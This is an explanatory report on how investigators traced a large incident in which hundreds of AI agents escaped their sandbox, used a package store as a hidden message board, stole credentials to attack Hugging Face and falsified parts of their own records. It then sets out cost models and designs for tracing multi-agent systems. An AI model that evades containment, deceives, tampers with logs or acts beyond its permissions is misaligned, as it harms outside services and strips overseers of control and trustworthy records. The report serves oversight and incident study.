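Files make up 87 percent of the entries, but the average file was split across 179 entries. To count each file once, the investigators gave each piece of a 200-piece file a weight of 1/200. With this weighting, files were only about 8 percent of the classified items.

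The number of messages depends on the counting method. The message categories in the table add up to about 70,700, but the report also gives a figure of about 63,000 for messages that weren't files. A third count, based on the transcripts, came to about 110,000. The investigators think this is too high, mainly because it includes messages that agents tried and failed to post. "More than 70,000 messages and files" is a fair summary, though the second digit is unreliable.

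### Who wrote a message

Agents chose their own names and usually put them in their messages. Such a name is a declared link, but it can be hard to recognize as a name. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent, and usually one of the main organizers.

On 13 July, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, which ties a message to whoever holds the key. But only 19 identities published keys, and they signed 429 messages, about 0.6 percent of the total.

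A better way to identify who wrote a message is to search the transcripts for the tool call that posted it. The investigators did this exhaustively only for small random samples, because searching for every message would have taken too long. For the rest, they had a model go through the transcripts one context window at a time and pick the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important messages the agent read in each window. Matching the reads with the writes showed which agents had influenced which others, at least through the messages the model picked.

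This let the investigators describe how the board was organized. They followed the assignments in 30 randomly chosen transcripts and found that nine agents (30 percent) had at some point received work that came from one coordinator, directly or through others. That coordinator clearly influenced many other agents, but with so few transcripts, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 percent.

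### Rebuilding the missing times

The entries on the board had timestamps, but the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each agent. OpenAI said it couldn't work out when every action happened with the time and computing power available. Without those times, the investigators couldn't line up what different agents were doing.

They used moments when an agent saw the time, such as when it ran a command that prints the date or received a dated reply from a website. Many of these moments occurred only because the agents had internet access that OpenAI hadn't intended. Software then evenly spaced the steps between each pair of known times.

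Suppose an agent sees that it is 14:00 at step 200 and 14:10 at step 260. Step 230 is halfway between them, so interpolation gives an estimate of 14:05. But if step 201 was a tool call that took eight minutes, the other 59 steps took the remaining two minutes in total, and the agent finished step 230 at about 14:09.

To test the method, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbors and compared the estimate with the known time. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours.

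The test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden time usually has other known times close to it. OpenAI therefore looked up the exact times of 20 actions, ten with known times and ten with estimated times. The known times were correct to within seconds, and the estimates to within a few minutes. This is reassuring, but ten estimates are too few to rule out that as many as a quarter of such estimates are bad.

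A clock error of 12 seconds is negligible in a graph of activity by the hour, but when two agents seem to have made the same discovery a few seconds apart, it can put them in the wrong order. The best evidence of order is then a message that one agent wrote and the other read, because by Lamport's rule the message was written before it was read, whatever the clocks show.

### Twelve questions for 1,300 transcripts

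Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. If the average was five million (OpenAI withheld the real figure), the set totaled 6.5 billion tokens, which would take a person about 37 years to read without a break. At the highest speed OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute, a model could read them all in about 16 minutes.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to go through the full set of transcripts 12 times with a different question each time. In one pass, the model looked for agents that took part in the attack, and in another, for agents that helped others without any benefit to their own task. For each part of a transcript, it listed the relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the others, and wrote a report.

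The figure of 700 attackers comes from one of these sweeps, so it is a model's judgment. It includes some loosely involved agents, because searching the web for Hugging Face passwords was enough to count. Another sweep looked for agents that considered alerting a human. It flagged ten, of which the investigators accepted between three and six as real, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

A person can check a flagged passage by reading it, but finding what a sweep missed is much harder. An early sweep for deception overlooked a type of behavior that a later sweep with a narrower question found in many transcripts. A person could estimate how many transcripts a sweep missed by reading a random sample of the unflagged ones. If they read 100 closely and found no missed cases, the true rate among unflagged transcripts would probably be under about 3 percent. But reading 100 transcripts of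 this length would take one person almost three years.

The agents that did the analysis also made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early graph. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages and often didn't put the most important findings first. The investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis from the sweeps on joint projects and team structures, so some answers may be in reports that nobody has read properly.

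GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

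GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. In a future case, a sensible precaution would be to repeat one or two sweeps on a sample of transcripts with a model from another company. Investigators could then read the passages on which the two models disagreed.

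### How the account changed as the record grew

| Visit | Transcripts | Share of the activity they contained |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | about 80, then 285 | not yet measured |
| 5–6 August | 285 | roughly 30 percent of activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | a little over 90 percent of activity on the board |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in. That's a reasonable way to find out how the attack worked, but it favors agents that took part and leaves out many that spent their time on other projects. The transcripts therefore give a poor picture of what the agents as a group were doing, and an investigator who had only these could easily conclude that the board existed for the attack.

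On the second visit, the investigators measured how much was missing. They took 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of these in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, or 40 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from about 20 to 64 percent, so we can conclude little more than that a lot was missing.

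OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 random messages. About 300 clearly concerned the attack, and OpenAI traced 25 percent of those to a transcript in the set. The larger sample narrowed the interval to about 20 to 30 percent. The search probably missed some writers who were in the set, so the estimate in the table is at the upper end of that interval.

For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address and the "zz" prefix. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The new rule was better because it didn't depend on what anyone thought the agents had been doing.

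With the fuller record, the investigators could now see large joint projects involving dozens or hundreds of agents. Most of these projects had begun before the attack. From its own reconstruction, Hugging Face believed that the agents attacked to steal the solutions to their exercises. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained in the wrong way.

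The agents' written reasoning supports this second view, but it shows only the reason they gave. The order of events is stronger evidence. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise, and the main attack on Hugging Face came more than two days later. By then they had little need to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test turned out not to check how an agent got its answer, so they could have submitted the ones they produced.

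*The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes a post in which Greenblatt wrote that the investigators' understanding "shifted greatly" on the last visit. If they had stopped after the first or second visit, they would have published a less accurate account, though their drafts warned that important events might be missing.

### Estimating what is still missing

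The investigators tested the final set in the same way. They took another 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July, leaving out pieces of files, and had an agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more it found the agent but not the action, usually because the transcript ended too early or a restart had erased that part of it. (The report's detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so it may have counted one message twice.)

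The 99 messages with a known agent show how many of the right agents are in the set, while the 93 with a known action show how much of those agents' activity the transcripts contain.

The simplest formula for a 95 percent interval works badly for shares this close to 100 percent. For 99 out of 100, it gives a range from 97 to 101 percent. A better one is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

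Here p is the share in the sample, n is the number of messages and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For 93 out of 100, the formula gives 0.914 ± 0.052, or about 86 to 97 percent. For 99 out of 100, it gives about 95 to 100 percent.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that their set includes the agents responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is the best estimate, but the sample alone doesn't quite establish it. If the true share were exactly 95 percent, about one sample in 27 would still include 99 or more traceable messages. A sample of 1,000 would have settled the question, and it might have been feasible because software did the searching.

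They estimated that the transcripts contain a little over 90 percent of the activity, which fits the first interval. As a cross-check, they used the times and lengths of restarts to estimate that restarts had erased 3 to 4 percent of what the agents did after finding the board.

A random sample gives every message equal weight. If 1 percent of 70,000 messages came from agents outside the set, any one of those 700 messages could have started a project. The sample also can't measure activity that never reached the board, and agents communicated in other parts of the package store and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 percent of the messages sent through the store, and the investigators think the outside channels were minor, but they didn't test either belief by sampling.

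Even a complete set of transcripts wasn't proof of everything it contained, because some agents had altered small parts of their own records.

### What the investigators were free to ask

OpenAI set the dates of the inquiry, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, what they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. It left out how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

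The investigators also had no access to the model behind about 95 percent of the agents, an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, so they couldn't use counterfactual replay. Ideally, they would have given the same model a solvable exercise to see whether it still looked for a way to cheat.

Without that test, the claim that impossible exercises drove the agents to cheat rests on their reasoning and on a pattern in the data. According to OpenAI's report, cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22 percent. But agents with easy exercises may have finished before they found the board, so some of this pattern could come from how long the agents ran.

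Jackson and Ford object that three people had six days to review over a thousand long transcripts, and that they had to rely on a model that had taken part in the episode. Their larger complaint is that OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they saw. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than 100, so readers of the public one often have to trust a paraphrase.

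Wijk and colleagues concede much of this. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to them except where the report mentions it. They also note that OpenAI twice invited them back when they found gaps in the data, and that they could not have done this kind of inquiry in the time available without AI. But Cotra agrees with the main objection and has written that nobody should have to rely on companies to share such data voluntarily.

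The completeness check is good evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI handed over a flattering selection of transcripts from that week. It can't resolve the complaint about scope, because a sample from one week doesn't show what happened in May or late July. An inquiry with legal powers could have set its own dates, though it would still have needed a model to read the transcripts.

### The same events in two companies' logs

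Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still didn't know whose agents had attacked it. Its staff had to explain more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the events to leading commercial models, which refused to process them because the material looked like an attack. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. They say it did in hours what would usually take days, and they didn't have to send any stolen passwords outside the company.

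The later, fuller reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Over those 108 hours, the agents took an action about every 22 seconds on average. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. Most of the evidence came from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, according to the company's summary, reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). While shutting the attack down, the company's staff recovered some of the agents' logs from that machine and matched them with Hugging Face's own.

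Grouping the actions into clusters reduced the number of items to read by almost two thirds, but 6,280 is still a lot. Failed attempts also need attention because, although they do no damage themselves, they can show what an agent was trying to do, and other agents may have learned from them.

Hugging Face's summary refers to "the agent", but Wijk and colleagues counted about 700. Hugging Face's logs recorded what happened to its systems, but not how many agents were responsible or what they had told one another. More detailed logs wouldn't have helped, because the agents communicated inside OpenAI.

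Some of the evidence was also public. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September, recovered over 80,000 pieces of the agents' code from public web links. Hugging Face said it already had this material.

OpenAI had an incident in its own systems and at first didn't connect it with Hugging Face's. The two companies shared no trace identifier, but stolen credentials linked the cases. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Both investigations had also found the same outside storage account. Identifiers that weren't designed for tracing can still link incidents if both sides record them and are willing to share what they find.

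OpenAI's technical report traces the episode back further than either of the other accounts:

- On 8 May, an agent without the internet access its task required tried to get out through the package store.
- On 12 May, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file, and others soon began to reply.
- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
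- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board. The on-call team advised that the test could continue.
- On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the store out. Staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it and replaced it.
- On 7 July, testing resumed, and by the next day the agents had a new board.

OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response. Old warnings look clearer in hindsight, and in May a stray note in a package store could easily have seemed like a curiosity. The response to the June alert is harder to excuse, because the staff who investigated it correctly identified both the agents and the board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the board's significance in early July. The people deciding whether to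 restart the tests hadn't read the relevant records.

### The Flash Crash and the record built after it

Stock markets faced a similar problem earlier, when automated trading programs became too fast for people to follow. In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indexes fell by 5 or 6 percent in a few minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Some shares briefly traded for a cent.

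The two responsible regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their joint explanation on 30 September, almost five months later. Trading took place on many exchanges and private markets, and no single record followed an order across them, so the regulators had to collect the data from each place and fit it together.

They concluded that a large automated sale of stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, had set off the fall. The seller's program was set to supply 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When other programs began rapidly trading the contracts among themselves, volume rose, so the seller's program sold faster. Each program followed its own rule correctly, but the fall resulted from how the programs affected one another, so nobody could find the cause in one firm's records.

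That account changed too. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the same futures market on the day of the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. The 2010 report hadn't mentioned him, and economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed.

In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of every order, change, cancellation and trade in American shares and options. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020, a decade after the crash. It works much like distributed tracing: each firm reports its own identifiers for an order and the identifiers it passes to the next firm, and the database joins them into a chain from the customer to the trade. Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of the national standard, and exchanges within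 100 microseconds, so investigators don't have to guess the time of an order from the orders before and after it.

The database takes in several hundred billion records a day. Its 2025 budget was about $249 million, more than four times the highest annual running cost the SEC expected when it approved the plan in 2016. At 300 billion records a day, that is about $3 per million records. The investigators at OpenAI used $400,000 of credits on 1.2 million board entries and 1,300 transcripts. The two figures aren't really comparable, because an order is a short record in a fixed format and a transcript can be longer than a shelf of books, but they suggest that most of the cost of explaining an agent incident comes from interpreting the records, and that a central database would save only part of it.

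The audit trail covers shares and options but not futures, which a different regulator oversees. The automated sale that the regulators blamed for the Flash Crash was in futures, and so were Sarao's orders. If the same events happened again, the database would show the fall in share prices in great detail but omit the trades that the authorities thought had started or worsened it. A shared record of agents' actions could have the same gap if it covered the companies that run the agents but not the outside services those agents use to pass messages.

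Its future is also disputed. Critics object to its cost and to the government requiring a database of people's trades. In February 2025, the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report customers' names, addresses and years of birth, so regulators who need a name now have to ask the broker. That July, a federal appeals court threw out the formula for sharing the costs between exchanges and brokers. At the end of 2025, the database was still operating while the SEC reviewed its scope, cost and funding.

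## Judging when tracing becomes the limiting factor

A company can rent a thousand more agents in an afternoon, but training people to explain the agents' work takes much longer. Tracing becomes the limiting factor when adding agents would still produce more good work, but the company could no longer answer for what they produce. A rough model of the costs helps show where that point is.

### A simple model of the cost

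If any agent may message any other, n agents have n(n − 1)/2 possible channels. In a tree, where each agent communicates only with its own lead and workers, they have n − 1.

| Agents | Any agent may reach any other | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9 |
| 40 | 780 | 39 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 999 |

Agents in a large system never use most of the possible channels, but an investigator can rule one out only if the records show that nothing passed through it. A shared message board connects everyone who writes on it with everyone who reads it, even though it looks like a single channel on a diagram. OpenAI had meant the 1,200 agents on the board in the Hugging Face incident to have no channels, but they could form about 719,000 pairs.

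Reading time is the next constraint. If the 1,300 transcripts from that incident averaged three million tokens, a more cautious guess than five million, they held 3.9 billion tokens. A person reads about 20,000 tokens an hour, so one person would need 195,000 hours to read them all, or nearly 100 years of full-time work. A hundred people could finish in a year, but each would have read only 1 percent of the material and would depend on the others for the rest.

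Most companies would trace only a sample of their agents' work. Suppose 1,000 agents each finish one output an hour, and five reviewers can each trace four outputs an hour back to their sources. In an eight-hour day, the reviewers trace 160 of the 8,000 outputs, or 2 percent. If 0.5 percent of outputs contain a certain fault, about 40 are faulty each day, and the chance that the reviewers trace none of them is 0.995<sup>160</sup>, or 45 percent. On those days, the company wouldn't learn that the fault exists. It would need 19 reviewers for a 95 percent chance of finding an example within a day, and 250 to trace everything.

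How reviewers pick their sample also affects whether they find a fault. If five agents make the mistake every hour and the other 995 never make it, reviewers who follow the same 20 agents all day still trace 160 outputs but have a 90 percent chance of missing the fault.

The same figures give the largest system that a team of reviewers can support:

agents = (reviewers × traces per hour) ÷ (outputs per agent per hour × share that needs tracing)

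Five reviewers can support 1,000 agents if 2 percent of outputs need tracing, 200 agents if 10 percent do, and only 20 if every output does. A company that must be able to explain every refused loan will therefore reach the limit with far fewer agents than one that writes product descriptions.

Four traces an hour is probably optimistic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops between the origin of an error and its first symptom. A 15-minute trace would leave three minutes per hop. If the records didn't show which of three possible sources each step had used, five hops would give 243 possible paths. In 26 of the runs, a second, independent fault contributed to the failure, so an investigator who stopped at the first explanation would have missed part of the cause.

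### How errors spread as agents are added

The share of faulty outputs may rise as the system grows, although the model assumes it stays the same. Suppose 40 workers each get their part of a report wrong 1 percent of the time, independently, and one wrong part spoils the report. The report then fails 33 percent of the time (1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup>). *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that under these assumptions, n workers fail at most n times as often as one. A coordinator that catches three errors in four would cut the 40 workers' failure rate to under 10 percent.

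*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. It reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members did not communicate, and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator.

These two figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They are not failure rates. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Averaged over all tasks, single agents failed 53.4 percent of the time, teams without communication 63.0 percent and teams with a coordinator 53.7 percent. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between the teams, their measure of error growth had no statistically significant effect on success.

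Their results on the length of traces matter more here. The number of turns, or rounds of reasoning and response, roughly followed this formula:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)<sup>1.724</sup>

It gives 36 turns for four agents and 109 for eight, so doubling the team roughly triples the amount to read. Team structure also affects the number of turns. With three agents, teams without communication averaged 11.4 turns, and teams whose members all debated with one another averaged 26.1.

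Applying the formula to thousands of agents would be a mistake, because Kim and colleagues tested no team larger than nine, used 2025 models and allowed about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. By contrast, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run had 10,000 agents and produced roughly 13 million output tokens per agent.

The inputs that agents share may matter more than the number of agents. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted factual errors in six kinds of multi-agent workflow that answered questions from several documents. When every agent that read the shared input received the error, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. All three models were from the Qwen family, so the drops may differ in size for other models. The forecast table in the sales report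 was such an input for workers 17 and 23.

An agent is also more likely to adopt an error when several other agents repeat it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats each repetition as another chance to persuade the agent. If each has a 30 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. The study also tested six agent frameworks by planting an error in the first agent's instructions. When the agents worked in a chain, the error advanced one agent at a time, which makes it fairly easy to trace back.

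Studies of this kind can overstate how far an error spreads if they score messages carelessly. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored an experiment with three travel-planning agents and found that the automated judge had marked agents as wrong for reporting a teammate's mistake. Such a judge would count "worker 17's figure of 4.2 million looks wrong" as another copy of the error.

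### The case that tracing is becoming the limit

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis for the Hugging Face investigation, argues that the difficulty of understanding incidents is growing faster than AI's ability to help people understand them. The analysis agents made many mistakes even though they were about as capable as the agents they studied. Each could read only a tiny part of the transcripts at once, and agents may also have trouble getting useful analysis from subagents.

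Greenblatt also lists circumstances that made this incident easier to investigate than later ones may be. The agents reasoned and wrote to one another in ordinary language, and they generally weren't much more capable than people. The investigators had no strong reason to expect their own analysis agents to sabotage the work. A future incident could also be much larger, for example if teams of agents were running entire companies.

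The argument is plausible, but it compares two rates of change using evidence mainly from one investigation. A fairer test would be a similar investigation later, with newer models both causing the incident and analyzing it. Some of the difficulty also came from gaps in the records, such as missing timestamps and a first set of transcripts that left out most of the agents, which better logging could have fixed without any improvement in AI.

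Better logging alone wouldn't have solved every problem. Wijk and colleagues estimate that in about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents made the record show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot, but a more careful attempt would be harder to detect.

A group of agents can also do something that no single trace reveals. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that used Claude to divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, then gave those tasks to other Claude agents. A reviewer could have read any one agent's trace correctly and found little wrong. Under the review model above, that trace would count as a success, although the reviewer would have needed to read several traces together to see the campaign.

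Anderson also points out that agents can go wrong together because they share an environment or pick up ideas from one another. A company that assumes its agents make mistakes independently could underestimate the damage one event might do. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another family, so that the monitor is less likely to go wrong in the same way.

### The case against

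AI also made the Hugging Face investigation possible in the time available, and even an unreliable model can save reviewers a lot of work. Suppose the company with 1,000 agents has a model screen every output, and the model flags 90 percent of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good ones. It flags 434 outputs a day, of which 36 are faulty. The five reviewers can trace 160 of the flagged outputs and will find about 13 faulty ones a day, more than 16 times as many as when they choose outputs at random. They are still the bottleneck, because 274 flagged outputs go untraced each day.

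Large web companies have also run enormous systems for years with incomplete traces. Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan (2023), in *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture*, counted 18,500 active services at Meta, with more than 12 million running copies. A service is a program that does one job for other programs, such as storing a photo or ranking posts. About 11,100 of the services were atypical, mainly because one platform registered each machine-learning model as a separate service, but the remaining 7,400 still make a very large system.

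Meta's services had 393,622 links between them, about 0.1 percent of the 342 million needed to connect every service with every other. The network also kept changing. Over 22 months, Meta introduced 180,000 new service names and retired about 90 percent of them.

Meta's tracing system leaves out a lot by design. It recorded only one in 10,000 requests about advertisements. In traces from the service that ranks posts, 80 percent of the call paths that reached a depth of three ended at a service whose further calls the system hadn't recorded. Most of those traces were shallower, so this gap affected only a minority of them. But the deepest paths, where an investigator may most need help, were the most likely to end early.

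Alibaba's published traces cover a similarly large system. *A Microservice Graph Generator with Production Characteristics* (2024) describes more than 20 million call graphs from over 17,000 services in 13 days. Many of the traces contradict themselves. The DOCC Lab at Tufts University found that discarding the inconsistent ones left 58 percent of a 2021 dataset and 86 percent of a 2022 dataset. The lab's repair method raised those shares to 84 and 99 percent, so at least some inconsistent traces can still be useful.

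These companies operate huge systems without a complete trace of everything the systems do. Samples are informative because the companies' services repeat much of the same work. In the three kinds of request that Huye and colleagues studied, 72 to 82 percent of the service functions that called others called the same set of functions more than half the time. A fault in such a pattern will soon appear in another sample. But a company that asks forty agents for one sales report can't sample that report again, so these companies' experience is a better guide to spotting common faults than to explaining one particular result.

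### Checking an output instead of tracing it

Some outputs don't need a trace because anyone can check them directly. The newsletter article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading one line a second without sleep, a person would need more than six months to finish it. The communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks, without having to know what Claude had tried, in what order or why.

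This works because mathematicians can state precisely what counts as success before the work starts, and a program can test every step against that statement. Other outputs meet these conditions only partly:

| Output | Check that needs no trace | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program verifies every step | The formal statement may differ from the intended one |
| Delivery schedule | A program tests it against every rule | A rule may be missing |
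| Software | Engineers run tests | It may fail on inputs that nobody tested |
| Sales forecast | An analyst compares it with past sales | Smaller errors may look normal |
| Strategy or research argument | Experts judge it | The experts may all miss the same flaw |

Comparing the forecast of 4.2 million units with last year's 400,000 would have shown immediately that it was wrong. A forecast of 440,000 when the right figure was 420,000 would have passed the same check, because sales can easily change by that much in a year.

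Checking is weakest when the output is an argument that nobody can fully test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI research agents may produce arguments that humans can't evaluate and make mistakes unlike those people make. Models with the same weights and training may also make similar errors, so a second checker may catch little that the first missed. Two checkers that each miss 10 percent of flaws will both miss only 1 percent if their errors are independent, but still 10 percent if they miss the same flaws.

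A correct output also doesn't show that the agents behaved acceptably while producing it. In the Hugging Face incident, checking the agents' answers would not have revealed the break-in. Direct checking can replace tracing only if the company doesn't need to know where the result came from and has separately limited what the agents can do while they work. An agent that only writes proofs on an isolated computer meets these conditions much better than one that can send email.

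### Making a system cheaper to trace

With fewer channels, an investigator has fewer paths to search. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents sets of 20 programming tasks. Some teams received a fixed division of the work, and others divided it themselves.

| Median result | Fixed division | Agents divided the work |
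|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The agents that divided the work themselves sent more messages, overwrote one another's files and sometimes started on a function before the parts it needed existed. On the median run they were slower than a single agent. With a fixed division, though, faster agents couldn't take over from a slow one. The study didn't measure tracing, but somebody may have to explain every failed test, and overwriting a file can destroy the evidence.

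A tree of permitted channels has other drawbacks. Each group lead can become a bottleneck and can leave facts out of its summaries. The company also has to block all other channels, because agents may find their own ways to communicate.

If each shared file or table has a single writer, a wrong value in it can only have come from that writer. Mieczkowski and colleagues saw no overwriting when each agent had its own tasks, but they didn't test the single-writer rule separately from the fixed division of work. The drawback is that other agents have to wait. If one writer takes a tenth of a second per change, it can make ten changes a second, so a system like Cursor's, which peaks at about 1,000 changes a second, would need about 100 writers for separate parts of the code. A single writer can also still write wrong values. Only the forecasting model wrote to the forecast table, which made the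 wrong figure easier to trace but didn't stop it from spreading.

Structured messages would have helped more in that case. Instead of a sentence, worker 17 could have sent a record with separate fields for the number, its unit, its source and last year's value. Software could then have rejected a tenfold jump before the number reached the report. Kim and colleagues found that teams whose members checked one another's work made 22.7 percent fewer factual errors on average than single agents, and 31.4 percent fewer on financial tasks, where they think the structured numbers made checking easier. They didn't compare structured messages with free text on the same tasks, so this is only indirect evidence. Fixed fields leave out anything the designer didn't expect, such as a worker's remark that something odd happened on Monday, so each message should also include a free-text field.

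Checkpoints shorten the search by saving the system's state at regular intervals and testing it before the work continues. A checkpoint every 500 steps would divide the 6,000 steps behind the sales report into 12 stretches. An investigator who can tell whether a saved state contains the error could find the right stretch by examining at most four checkpoints, halving the range each time. This works only if the error stays visible once it has entered. Checkpoints also take up storage, and every agent has to wait for the slowest one to reach each checkpoint.

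A checkpoint that compares the current draft with everything the agents have already read might catch some errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 90 percent of the failed runs from Magentic-One, the hand-built team of five agents, contained unused evidence against the error.

A company may not need a check at every agent. Yu and colleagues measured how each agent responded to planted errors and used the results to choose one agent in each workflow to receive extra evidence from a search. Compared with no search, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16 percent more tokens. Giving the evidence to every agent used about 1.7 to 1.8 times as many tokens as giving it only to the chosen one, while accuracy was almost the same with one model, slightly worse with another and clearly better with the third. The measurements also take extra work, because Yu and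 colleagues recommend about 100 samples per agent.

The same reviewers can catch more faults if they sample outputs by risk. *Gleaner* (2026) explains that sampling traces after they finish can favor rare and abnormal ones, while sampling at the start tends to discard them. For the company with 1,000 agents, suppose software labels the riskiest 10 percent of outputs, and these contain 60 percent of the faults. If the reviewers spend 80 percent of their time on those outputs and the rest on a random sample of the others, the chance of missing the fault all day drops from 45 percent to under 2 percent. But they now trace only 32 ordinary outputs a day. A new kind of fault that affects 0.5 percent of ordinary outputs and none of the risky ones would go unnoticed on 85 percent of days.

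A smaller team reduces all of these burdens, and for some work it loses little performance. Kim and colleagues found that using a team brought almost no average gain across their tasks. Teams with a coordinator did 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research the parts separately, but all the teams did 39 to 70 percent worse on a planning task in which each step depended on the last. Teams also tended to lose their advantage when a single agent could already complete more than about 45 percent of the tasks.

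The possible gain in speed depends on how much of the work agents can do at the same time. If that share is p, Amdahl's law limits n agents to 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/n) times the speed of one. If half the work must happen in order, five agents can be at most 1.67 times as fast as one, and a million can't be twice as fast. If agents can do 95 percent of the work in parallel, the limit is 20 times the speed of one agent, and cutting the team could slow the work a lot.

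The best first steps for the sales report would be to put a unit on every number and to compare the results automatically with last year's sales. Both take little effort, and either could have stopped the error. Cutting the team from forty agents to ten would have shortened the trace, but one of the ten would probably still have copied the number.

### Signs that the limit has been reached

An operator can look for several warning signs:

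- **The backlog keeps growing.** If 25 outputs a day need an explanation and reviewers finish 20, a month of 22 working days leaves 110 unexplained.
- **Routine traces fail more often.** Reviewers can pick 20 finished outputs at random each month and try to trace each one within an hour. A drop from 18 successes to 15 could easily be chance, but a drop from 18 to 8 almost certainly isn't.
- **New records keep overturning the explanation.** This happened in the Hugging Face investigation.
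- **Nobody reads the analysis.** Agents can write reports faster than people can check them, so the number of reports is a poor measure of understanding.
- **Staff restart failed runs without finding the cause.** This is sensible for a rare, harmless failure, but if the same fault keeps returning, the company is paying for it repeatedly.

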